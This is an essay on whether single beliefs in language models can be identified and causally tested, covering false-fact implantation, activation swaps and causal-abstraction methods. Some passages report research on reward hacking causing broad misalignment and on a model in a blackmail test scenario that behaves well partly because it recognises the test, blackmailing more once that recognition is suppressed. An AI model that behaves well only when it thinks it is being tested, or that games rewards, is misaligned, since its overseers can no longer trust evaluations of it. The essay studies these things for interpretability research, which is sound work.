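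Slocum and colleagues tested more than whether the model could state the fact. The model that had learned about cakes had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Other tests challenged the false fact. In one, a second model argued against it for four turns. In another, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also used truth probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to distinguish true statements from false ones using the activations the statements produce in the model.

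| Method | Does the model use the fact in related tasks? | Does the fact survive challenge? | Does an ordinary truth probe classify it as true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | Mostly | Often not | Mostly |
| AlphaEdit | Mostly not | Mostly not | Mostly not |
| Training on documents | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |

Training worked less well on facts that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For most other facts, the probes classified the implanted statement as true and the original one as false. This revision is reasonable, since nobody should believe both statements, and AlphaEdit usually didn't achieve it.

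Implanting a fact by training on documents still changes more than one belief. Slocum and colleagues surrounded each fact with a detailed story, including supporting evidence and consequences, partly because a bare claim leaves so much open, such as whether a year would be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law. Some of the model's later answers that fit the implanted fact may therefore have come from the documents and not from the model revising its other beliefs. Training and editing also supply a contrary belief instead of just removing one, as telling people things does.

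The old belief may also survive the change. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when shown a text asserting the law and asked what was wrong, the model could identify the law as false. A natural interpretation is that the model held two incompatible standing beliefs and the question determined which became active. If so, an experimenter who assumed the old belief was gone would be mistaken, and that belief could still act as a backup.

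### How far the effects of training spread

One of the 24 facts was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and unanimous approval. A model with this belief might mention Relyvrio when asked about choosing a career in health policy. A person with the same belief would have no reason to mention it there, so this is spillover rather than revision. Slocum and colleagues found such intrusions much more often after training on the documents alone. Mixing in web pages and starting each document with a special marker reduced the intrusions but did not quite eliminate them. The model learned to raise the topic mainly after the marker.

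In the Relyvrio case, the implanted belief became active where it was irrelevant, which need not involve any false belief about careers. If implanted beliefs do this, an experimenter who implants one to see what it causes would overestimate how often such a belief is active.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested more directly whether other beliefs stay fixed. Working mainly with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, they trained separate copies on one false fact each. They then measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" registered in a copy's activations while it processed a false statement. These words barely registered for the fact the copy was trained on but still registered for other false facts, so the training had not made the model credulous in general.

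In their other check, they asked models whether various things were real or fictional, using 24 real things, well-known fictions like Hogwarts, and invented ones like "orrenite". Copies trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real from fictional, which counts as spillover on any account of which beliefs it is reasonable to revise. Yet the copies' scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning differed from the original model's by no more than noise. Whether the other beliefs seem to stay fixed therefore depends a good deal on which ones are checked.

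Sutradhar and Roger mainly wanted to avoid retraining a model for every fact. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document's fact before it between special tags. Then they put a new false fact between the tags and asked the model about it. They counted the model as believing the fact only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the tags as its source. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 9 per cent in the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000.

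This helps when comparing two beliefs because the weights are the same with and without the new fact, so adding it can't damage the weights that store the hotel belief. But a fact that exists only while it is in the prompt is not much like a standing belief, and the model gave it up more easily when challenged than it did facts implanted by separate training. Further training that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the tags raised the rate again, but as Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge, it may only have taught the model not to mention the source.

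A belief can also pass most of these tests and still not have the effect it should on later learning. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that described reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable behaviour. The models came to speak well of it. Learning to reward hack can make a model misbehave much more widely. This effect should have been weaker if the models really saw reward hacking as acceptable, but they still became broadly misaligned when they learned to do it. Telling a model during that later training that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent this. So the documents changed what the models endorsed without removing the link between reward hacking and bad conduct. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add new associations predictably but have unpredictable effects when they must override old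 ones.

### Beliefs that a model holds and does not use

The Clouseau case depends most on whether a belief can be present without being used. This has been a problem in practice. In *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2026), Højmark and Scheurer report that models could often state an implanted fact when asked but showed no sign of it in their reasoning and actions on later tasks. In their illustration, a model has learned that European regulators prefer defensive programming but doesn't consider this when it rewrites some code. Training on documents about rewriting that kind of code for European compliance makes the model more likely to consider it.

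These models seem to have dispositions that are stored in shared weights but active on one occasion and idle on another, which Ramsey and colleagues doubted was possible. A sceptic could reply that the model has learned only to answer questions about regulators, and that this is too narrow to be a belief. The inverse cube case is harder to dismiss this way, because the same model used the law to work out answers to physics problems and rejected it in another setting.

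Højmark and Scheurer worked mostly with the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and a typical run used about 9,600 documents. After training, between 2 and 10 per cent of the larger model's responses could trail off into gibberish, and trained models did worse on general tests. So researchers can change a plausible standing belief, along with much that follows from it, while leaving most others roughly as they were. That may be enough to show that beliefs of this kind affect behaviour. It is less useful for deciding whether p or q produced one particular answer, since a small disturbance to q could have changed that answer.

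### Changing active states

An experimenter can avoid retraining by changing activations during a single episode. An early and influential case is Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) reports that probes could then read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

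Even if a probe can recover the board from the model's activations, the model may not use a representation of the board, because the probe might be computing the board from a list of moves. So Li and colleagues edited the activations to change the encoded state of one square, for example from black to white, and let the model continue. Its predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. They had changed one piece of active information while the rest of the board and all the weights stayed the same.

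Othello-GPT plays only one game, and its representations of the squares are not competing reasons for an action. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) did something similar with several versions of Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude. At each word, such a model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction of change in this list that, on average over a thousand texts, would make the model more likely to produce that word then or later. A large component in the "spider" direction suggests that the model is representing spiders, whether or not it goes on to mention them.

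They gave the model the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The spider direction became active in the middle layers, although "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. They then exchanged the spider component for the ant component. If h is the list of numbers, v_s and v_a are the two directions, and c_s and c_a are the amounts of each in h, the new list is

h′ = h + (c_a − c_s)(v_s − v_a).

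For example, if the list has 5 units of spider and 1 of ant, the formula removes 4 units of spider, adds 4 of ant and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step of this kind, swapping that step for a random alternative produced the matching answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the ant direction already contained a little of "6" and the first swap had simply inserted the answer. Swapping the middle step took effect in distinctly earlier layers than swapping the answer, as it should if the model first identifies the animal and then computes its number of legs.

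The swap leaves standing beliefs untouched, which matters for the dispute about single beliefs. The model must still contain the information that ants have six legs, or it could not have answered 6. The swap changes only which stored fact the model uses. This is much closer to leaving the hotel belief unused than to deleting it.

Both beliefs can be active at once. This was a difficulty for Shea's clusters, because a layer can't be in two places at the same time. On Gurnee and colleagues' description, one state can contain components in about 25 of these word directions, and a model told to think about two things could represent both at the same word. In another experiment, they gave the model blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about a third of the way through the network, the state was usually close to one country or the other. This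 shows that a network with superposed storage can settle on one of two contents when its input is ambiguous between them, though it doesn't show that there is always a definite answer about which of two beliefs a model is using.

### When a representation is active but idle

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model passages in Spanish. "Spanish" was about equally active in four tasks. When they replaced it with "French", the model identified the passage as French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. They found the same pattern across eight passages.

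So one representation can be present in two tasks and affect the outcome of only one, as people suppose Clouseau's belief about the hotel can. But the model could hardly have continued the passage in fluent Spanish without some information about which language to use, and Gurnee and colleagues note that this information was available and in use in every task. The model must therefore have used its belief that the text was Spanish in a form that the swap did not reach. If a belief can have more than one active representation, as this suggests it may, then finding that one of them had no effect on a task doesn't show that the belief had none.

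A similar question is whether a model has redundant routes to a newly learned fact. *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests whether the model retrieves such a fact when it first reads the relevant name, just before it answers, or both. The common method of copying activations from one run into another is poorly suited to this test because it usually overwrites earlier information along with its target. The paper instead inserts selected weights from the model that learned the fact into the model that did not.

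Another way to deal with a second route is to hold it fixed, as in the Claude experiments. For 90 questions with a hidden middle step, Gurnee and colleagues built a fuller representation of that step and divided it into a part made up of word directions and a much larger remainder. Swapping the first part produced the matching answer in 61 per cent of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. When they repeated the second swap with the relevant word directions held at their values from the untouched run, the rate fell to 6 per cent, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the word directions. The causal-model repair requires this kind of comparison.

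### Two reasons not to blackmail

One of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments resembles Clouseau's situation more closely, because either of two beliefs could explain what the model did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's e-mail. It learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. In 180 runs it never attempted blackmail. It might have refrained because it thought blackmail was wrong, or because it had recognised the scenario as a test. In 71 per cent of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test.

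Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the directions for a set of words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The model then described the scenario as a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Suppressing the recognition made blackmail more likely, so at least in that sense, recognising the test was one cause of the model's good behaviour. The model still refrained in the other 167 runs, typically giving moral reasons.

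Those 167 runs don't show why the model refrained in the untouched ones. They are equally consistent with a model that had refrained on moral grounds all along and one that had refrained because it recognised the test, with its moral objection taking over once the recognition was gone. Stich's objection to the but-for test therefore applies here to a working system. The model's own account doesn't settle the question, because it might offer a moral reason that played no part until the experimenters removed the other one.

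An experimenter could also hold the second reason fixed here, by recording how active the moral objection was in an untouched run and keeping it at that level while suppressing the recognition. If blackmail became much more common than 7 per cent, the objection had been acting as a backup in many of the 167 runs. If it did not, the objection at its original level was probably enough. The experiment needs a representation of the objection that is as easy to find as those of "fake" and "fictional" were, but "blackmail is wrong" may not correspond to any short list of words.

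Both reasons may have caused the action, one through the other. Without the suppression, the model's reasoning often began with a statement that the scenario was a test of its ethics, and recognising the test may have prompted the moral objection. If so, it would be a mistake to ask which of the two reasons the model acted on in this case, but that wouldn't show that such questions have no answers.

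### States that a network does not normally reach

All of these experiments put the network into an artificial state. Ordinary text about an animal that spins webs would not produce strong activity for "ant" and little for "spider" at every word. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three widely used ways of changing activations and found that each produced states outside the network's normal range, even when the network behaved as the researchers had predicted.

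Combining parts of two normal states can easily produce one that the network never normally reaches. Suppose a network's normal states for some class of input fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle, even though each number occurs in a normal state.

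This can be harmless. If the next layer responds only to whether a number is positive, it makes no difference that the number is larger than usual. But an abnormal state can also produce the expected result by a route that the network never otherwise uses. Grant and colleagues constructed a network to demonstrate this. It has four inputs and three hidden units, with activations

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
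u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄),

and it classifies an input as A if any of these is above zero and as B otherwise. Its normal A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates only u₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates only u₂. Its normal B inputs, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate nothing. The third unit is never active.

To find what makes the network answer A, a researcher might add the average difference between A and B inputs, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a B input. Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers A. But u₁ and u₂ are still at zero, and the answer comes entirely from u₃, which no normal input activates. The change therefore doesn't show how the network ordinarily recognises an A.

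Finding that a change to the belief changes the outcome therefore shows only that the network has some route from the altered state to the outcome. Woodward asks only whether some possible intervention would change the outcome, so the altered state may still count as a cause in his general sense. But the route may have been inactive in the original episode, in which case the experiment doesn't show whether Clouseau used his train belief that afternoon. An experiment could also wrongly suggest that a belief he did use played no part, because suppressing it might push the network into a state that sets off an unrelated process leading to the same conclusion. Grant and colleagues also show that an abnormal state can leave behaviour unchanged in one context and alter it in another, so a few reassuring tests don't rule the problem out.

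The objection affects some experiments more than others. When researchers replace "spider" with "ant" and the answer becomes 6, an unintended effect of the change would have to produce the one number that fits ants. When they replace "France" with "China" across questions about a capital, a language and a continent, it would have to produce the fitting answer repeatedly. This is possible, but it is not the most likely explanation. In the blackmail experiment, the researchers predicted only that the model would behave worse, which an abnormal state might cause in many ways. The model mentioned a test much less often, which suggests that the suppression did what Gurnee and colleagues intended but doesn't rule out other effects.

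Grant and colleagues suggest keeping altered states close to normal ones as a partial remedy. They average normal states that already have the values the intervention is meant to produce, then penalise altered states for differing from that average. In a small artificial task, this cut a measure of abnormality from 0.032 to 0.007, while the interventions still gave the predicted result more than 99 per cent of the time. It also reduced abnormality in a model with 7 billion weights. They caution that a nearly normal state can still activate a pathway that is usually inactive.

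An experimenter would apply the remedy to Clouseau by collecting ordinary states in which he uses his belief about the train but not his belief about the hotel, and moving his present state towards them. She would first have to know which patterns of activity count as using the train belief.

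## Which descriptions of a network pick out real causes

An "alignment map" is a rule that assigns patterns of activity in a neural network to states, such as using the train belief. Researchers judge these maps by a test called causal abstraction. The test shows precisely how a belief with no units of its own can still be a variable in a correct causal model, but it is much too easy to pass if the experimenter can use any map.

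### A variable with no units of its own

In the four-weight memory, recalling the hotel fact gives (2, 1) and recalling the train fact gives (1, 3). Call the two output activations r₁ and r₂, and define two new quantities:

hotel in use = (3r₁ − r₂) / 5
train in use = (2r₂ − r₁) / 5

The two formulas give 1 and 0 for the reply (2, 1), 0 and 1 for (1, 3), and a half each for the mixed reply (1.5, 2). Together they are an alignment map. The map loses no information, because anyone can recover the activations by multiplying (2, 1) by the first result and (1, 3) by the second, and adding the two products.

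In terms of the new quantities, the rest of the network is a simple causal model in which the lie unit switches on if 3 × hotel + 4 × train is more than 2.5. We can test this model on the run after talk of trains. First, we change the network's activations so that "train in use" falls to 0 while "hotel in use" stays at 0. This leaves the output units at (0, 0), and the lie unit switches off. Next, we translate the original run into the simple model, which gives hotel 0, train 1 and lie on, and then set train to 0 in the model. The lie switches off again, so changing the value before or after translating gives the same result.

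If the two orders agree for every intervention that the simple model allows, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where L is the detailed system, H the simple model, i a change to L, ω(i) the matching change to H, and τ the translation from states of L to states of H. In their view, a system implements a computation if some translation of its variables satisfies this condition, relative to a class of translations that we are willing to allow.

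Neither output unit is dedicated to the train fact, but "train in use" still has a definite value on each run. An experimenter can change only that value, though she must adjust both units to do so, and the change has the effect that the simple model predicts. These are about the strongest conditions we could require of a cause that has no separate location.

### Swapping states between runs

Nobody can write down the map for a large network by hand, so researchers propose a simple model, guess which parts of the network hold the model's variables, and check the guess with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input and a source input, copy the part of the state thought to hold the variable from the source run into the base run, and let the base run continue. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the output the simple model predicts.

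Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example in which the obvious guess fails. A network has to answer "true" only if its inputs p and q are both 1. Its hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Someone might guess that h₁ holds p. Take a base input with p = 0 and q = 1, so that h₂ is 0.94, and copy in h₁ from a source where both inputs are 1, which is 0.60. The total is 1.54 and the network answers "false", although p is now supposed to be 1 and the answer should be "true". The guess failed because the network has turned its inputs through 20 degrees, so each hidden unit mixes p with q. If we turn the hidden state back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly p. Swapping that coordinate gives a total of 1.88,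 and the network answers "true".

Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. It keeps the network and the simple model fixed, starts from an arbitrary rotation of a layer's activations, and adjusts the rotation step by step so that more of the swaps match the simple model's predictions. Each coordinate of the rotated layer is a weighted sum of all the units, so the search can find a variable that is spread over the whole layer. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies the method to how language models keep track of pronouns.

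Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the search on a task from developmental psychology. The network sees two pairs of objects and must answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. The natural simple model has two variables, one for each pair, recording whether its objects match. In a trained network with 16 units in its first hidden layer, the search found a rotation under which every swap came out as predicted. When groups of units were swapped without rotation, at most 73 per cent of swaps came out as predicted, compared with about half for guessing.

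In their other experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another, as "a man is talking in a car" follows from "a man is talking in a taxi". A variable for whether the first word entails the second also reached 100 per cent, but it split almost perfectly into a record of one word and a record of the other. The variable for matching pairs did not split like this. Someone who looked only at the first score could have concluded that the model was using an active belief that taxis are cars, when the layer in question held "taxi" and "car" and the model had not yet compared them.

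A perfect score also does not establish what a variable represents. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that the accuracy measure is calculated without examining the inner workings of the simple model. Swapping the labels "hotel in use" and "train in use" throughout the four-weight memory leaves its score unchanged, because either fact leads to the same conclusion. Geiger and colleagues therefore require more than a causal role for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the thing.

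### Two circuits in one system

The task with pairs also has two correct descriptions that disagree about causes. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The variable B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs match, B₂ is 1 if the last two match, and the answer C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. They construct a small network that implements this circuit. Two of its hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are equal exactly when the first two inputs match, so B₁ corresponds to whether those two units are equal. Another two units do the same for B₂.

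In a second circuit, D₁ is again 1 if the first two inputs match. But D₂ takes all four inputs and is 1 if the pairs agree with each other, and the answer C copies D₂.

| First pair matches | Second pair matches | B₁ | B₂ | D₁ | D₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

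We can translate either circuit into the other without losing information, since D₂ is 1 when B₁ and B₂ are equal, and B₂ is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal. B₁ and D₁ have the same value on every run, but changing B₁ while holding B₂ fixed always flips the answer, whereas changing D₁ while holding D₂ fixed never does. The match in the first pair is therefore a cause of the answer in the B circuit, but in the D circuit it is a by-product with no effect on the answer, and the inputs affect the answer by another route.

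The disagreement is about what stays fixed. Changing D₁ while holding D₂ fixed amounts to changing B₁ and B₂ together. Conversely, setting B₁ to 0 in the second circuit would require setting D₁ to 0 and rewiring D₂ so that it is 1 whenever the last two inputs differ. It is strange to call that a change to one variable, but it is mathematically allowed. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) relies on the general result that a one-to-one redescription of a system's variables preserves any abstraction that held before.

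The same argument applies to Clouseau. In the earlier causal model, he used the train belief (A_T = 1) and not the hotel belief (A_H = 0). Replace A_H with a variable S, which is 1 if both beliefs are in use or both are idle, and 0 otherwise. That afternoon, S was 0. We concluded that he reasoned from the train belief because removing it while holding the hotel belief idle stopped the inference. If we hold S at 0 instead, removing the train belief brings the hotel belief into use, because the two must still differ, and Clouseau still draws his conclusion. The claim that he reasoned from the train and not the hotel therefore depends on holding A_H fixed rather than S. Proportionality doesn't help us choose between them, since S is no more and no less specific than A_H.

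When a system has separate parts, claims of this form do more than report somebody's choice of variables, though an eliminativist might conclude otherwise. If an engineer builds both circuits from real components, breaking the component for B₁ spoils the answers and breaking the one for D₁ has no effect, so each device has a description that fits its parts. The small network has separate hidden units for each pair, which favours the first circuit.

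But a network that shares its units has no such components to break. The four-weight memory also fits the other division into facts described earlier, whose cues are (1, 0) and (0, 1). On that division, the fact stored for (1, 0) produces the conclusion both after talk of hotels and after talk of trains. Both divisions pass the test of causal abstraction, so the test alone gives no reason to prefer the one that mentions the hotel and the train.

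### Any algorithm in any network

Two rival descriptions might be tolerable. With unrestricted maps there are far more than two. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly mild assumptions, any network that performs a task implements any algorithm for that task, provided that we allow every one-to-one translation of its layers. They assume that

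- the possible inputs could in principle be listed one by one, as all texts can;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer has, for each possible output, some state that leads to it;
- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm, with a unit to spare in each layer;
- the network gives the right answers.

To construct the map, the proof first gives new coordinates to every state that an ordinary input produces, chosen so that any one coordinate identifies the whole input. Since the input determines the value of every variable in the algorithm, those values can be read off any coordinate. Swapping coordinates between two runs creates a combination that no input would produce. For each such combination, the map assigns an unused network state that happens to lead to the output the algorithm requires, and there are always enough of these states. They are abnormal states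 of the kind that already made interventions hard to interpret, and here the map relies on them by design. The map is in effect an enormous lookup table, and it requires only that the later layers can produce each output.

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find one. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. In their task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then describes Kristi giving something away. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names recur. The most flexible maps were neural networks that can also run backwards.

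These maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on untrained, randomly initialised models. They could also match the algorithm to the two smallest models, which never learn the task even with full training.

The results over the course of training are more encouraging. The largest model tested, with 410 million weights, began to manage the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. Training evidently changed the network in a way that made the algorithm easier to find.

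The flexible maps' accuracy collapsed when the test used names that had not appeared in their training data. On the task with pairs, a map for an odd algorithm that stores the first object and leaves everything else to the last step stayed near chance with 1.28 million training examples. With only 1,000 examples to fit, the same kind of map memorised them, scoring over 99 per cent on those examples.

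Still, a high score from a flexible map is very weak evidence that "train in use" is a cause in a network. If the map is flexible enough, a researcher could get the same score for an algorithm in which Clouseau always reasons from the hotel.

### Whether linear maps are enough

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, in which every new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. Linear maps are easy to learn and to invert. They also match how the network computes, since a unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of the activations it receives. If a weighted sum recovers a variable, the network can therefore extract that variable in one step. An eight-layer map may recover something that the network could not extract in its remaining layers. Some researchers restrict the maps further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*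 (2026) uses linear maps that cannot stretch the states they act on, and notes that the maps between a given pair of models are not unique.

A network can also encode variables nonlinearly, however. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks encode each symbol's identity in the direction of a pattern and its place in the sequence in the pattern's size. When they wrote, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a large pretrained language model that was encoded this way and had been shown to be a cause. The restriction to linear maps may therefore be a reasonable guess about how such models develop, but the idea of a cause doesn't require it. If Clouseau's brain encoded trains nonlinearly, his belief about the train could still make him suspicious.

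Linear maps also allow too many descriptions. Both ways of dividing the four-weight memory are linear, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can connect two unrelated things and make them look like one variable.

Their thought experiment can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose a language model makes its verbs agree with their subjects, using an activation n that makes the verb plural when n is above 0. Another unit, g, registers the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. "The man next to the counter" gives g = −3 and n = −1, and "the woman next to the counter" gives g = 3 and n = −1. Both subjects are singular, and the model correctly continues with "is". The same state can be described by the sum n + g and the difference n − g, which is a 45-degree rotation apart from scale. The man's sum is −4 and his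 difference is 2, while the woman's sum is 2. If we copy her sum into his run, keep his difference, and convert back to the original activations, n becomes (2 + 2) / 2 = 2, and the model continues with "are". The swap changes n because the sum includes g, which differs between the two sentences. Gender therefore appears to control the number of the verb, even though g has no outgoing connections.

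Real models allow the same thing. Sutter, Yao and colleagues made a subject's gender control the verb in a Pythia model, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Nobody would believe that the model normally uses that variable, so the result is harmless. Their other case is more worrying, because researchers had seriously proposed that Llama 3.1 8B uses a variable for whether to carry the one when it adds two-digit numbers. The map found a variable that controlled the answer in the right way. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, for example, should change the answer from 91 to 81. But the model hardly depended on this variable. When they deleted the two dimensions that the map used, it still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before.

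They also found a geometric way to tell such cases apart. In a genuine case, such as a singular or plural subject controlling the verb, ordinary sentences already lie in the regions that produce the right verbs, so the difference between singular and plural sentences is also what changes the output. In the false cases, ordinary inputs differ along one direction, but the output changes along another, roughly at right angles to it. This seems to me the right kind of requirement for a claim about causes, and a better one than linearity.

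The test is whether the network's own ordinary variation produces the effect. The description "train in use" passes in the four-weight memory. Runs in which the memory recalls nothing end at (0, 0) with the lie unit off, runs after talk of trains end at (1, 3) with the unit on, and the swap moves the state between these same two points.

### New cases and simplicity

Geiger and colleagues keep the permissive definition of implementation but deny that every true claim about what a system implements explains much. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do with untested inputs and after further learning. Suppose a child has solved the task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results, she should also manage pairs of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, she had something narrower than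 the general variable "these two match".

Research on language models provides some evidence that this works. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when a model would answer correctly on inputs unlike the ones they had studied. Features with a distinctive causal role predicted this better than features chosen without regard to causes. The answer-key maps do badly by the same standard because they failed on new names.

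For beliefs, the demand for prediction comes from commonsense psychology, and researchers have not added it for convenience. Geiger and colleagues find it hard to see what more we could demand if we wanted to explain only one narrowly defined behaviour of one system at one time. If we wanted to explain only the conclusion Clouseau reached that afternoon, "the train and not the hotel" would therefore have many equally good rivals. But saying that he reasoned from the train also implies that he relied on the same belief that would keep him from waiting on the platform, and that he loses his grounds if the train was running. Ramsey and colleagues made this point when they said that belief predicates are projectable.

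Prediction even helps us choose between descriptions of the four-weight memory, where both divisions predict exactly the same replies but differ over learning. If the train service resumes and the memory learns a new answer to the train cue, the train fact changes and the hotel fact stays the same. On the rival division, both facts change, each by half as much and in opposite directions. The division into hotel and train therefore lets us predict what learning about trains will leave unchanged. This advantage depends on the memory continuing to meet the cues (1, 1) and (1, −1). With the same weights and different cues, the rival division might do better, so a claim about one act of recall depends partly on the network's surroundings. Anyone who uses prediction to choose between descriptions has to accept this drawback.

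The remaining candidate is simplicity. A rotation is simpler than an answer key the size of the input space. The Pythia results suggest that preferring simpler maps is more than a matter of taste, since simpler maps became sufficient as the model learned the task. But there is no agreed way to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear maps in their own experiment but admit that they cannot justify this formally.

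Simplicity also depends on the starting point. The same formula gives D₂ from the B variables and B₂ from the D variables, so neither circuit is simpler in itself. We have to measure simplicity from the network's actual activations and weights. A map that is simple by this measure can encode little of the answer itself, which makes simplicity useful evidence. But simplicity cannot define what a real cause is, because the false gender variable needed only a simple map, and a real variable might need a complicated one.

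### Finding a role and making one

The theorem makes Ramsey and colleagues' concession about a hidden discrete coding look rash. If any map counts, almost every network has such a coding, and a researcher can claim to have discovered one without learning anything about the network she is studying. The eliminativist can fairly reply that the researcher made the coding herself.

Running the same search on an untrained network of the same size is a good check. If the search does as well there as in the trained network, its success comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran this check on their rotations. In small random networks the search could not beat chance, and it began to succeed only when the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input. Their perfect score on the task with pairs, from a layer of 16 units, therefore counts as a discovery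 about the trained network. The eight-layer maps for Pythia fail the same check at every size Sutter and colleagues tried.

Another check is to delete the variable, but like the but-for test, this can give the wrong result when the network has a backup. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that language models can compensate for missing components, so a model that still adds correctly without its carry variable may have been using it before the deletion.

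Some cases will fall between finding a variable in the network and creating one through the map. Halfway through Pythia's training, the model gets some of the names right, and a linear map matches the algorithm on some swaps but not others. It would be a mistake to insist that the variable is either fully present or absent at that stage. Likewise, "train in use" could be a fair approximation for one person's brain and a poor one for another's.

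Network A has only four hidden units, so it is small enough to search thoroughly, and a random network of that size should give the search little to exploit. The search might find a variable for something like "this is a furry animal" but none for "dogs have fur". That result would support Ramsey and colleagues' claim about their own network, and it would be much better evidence than inspecting the weights.
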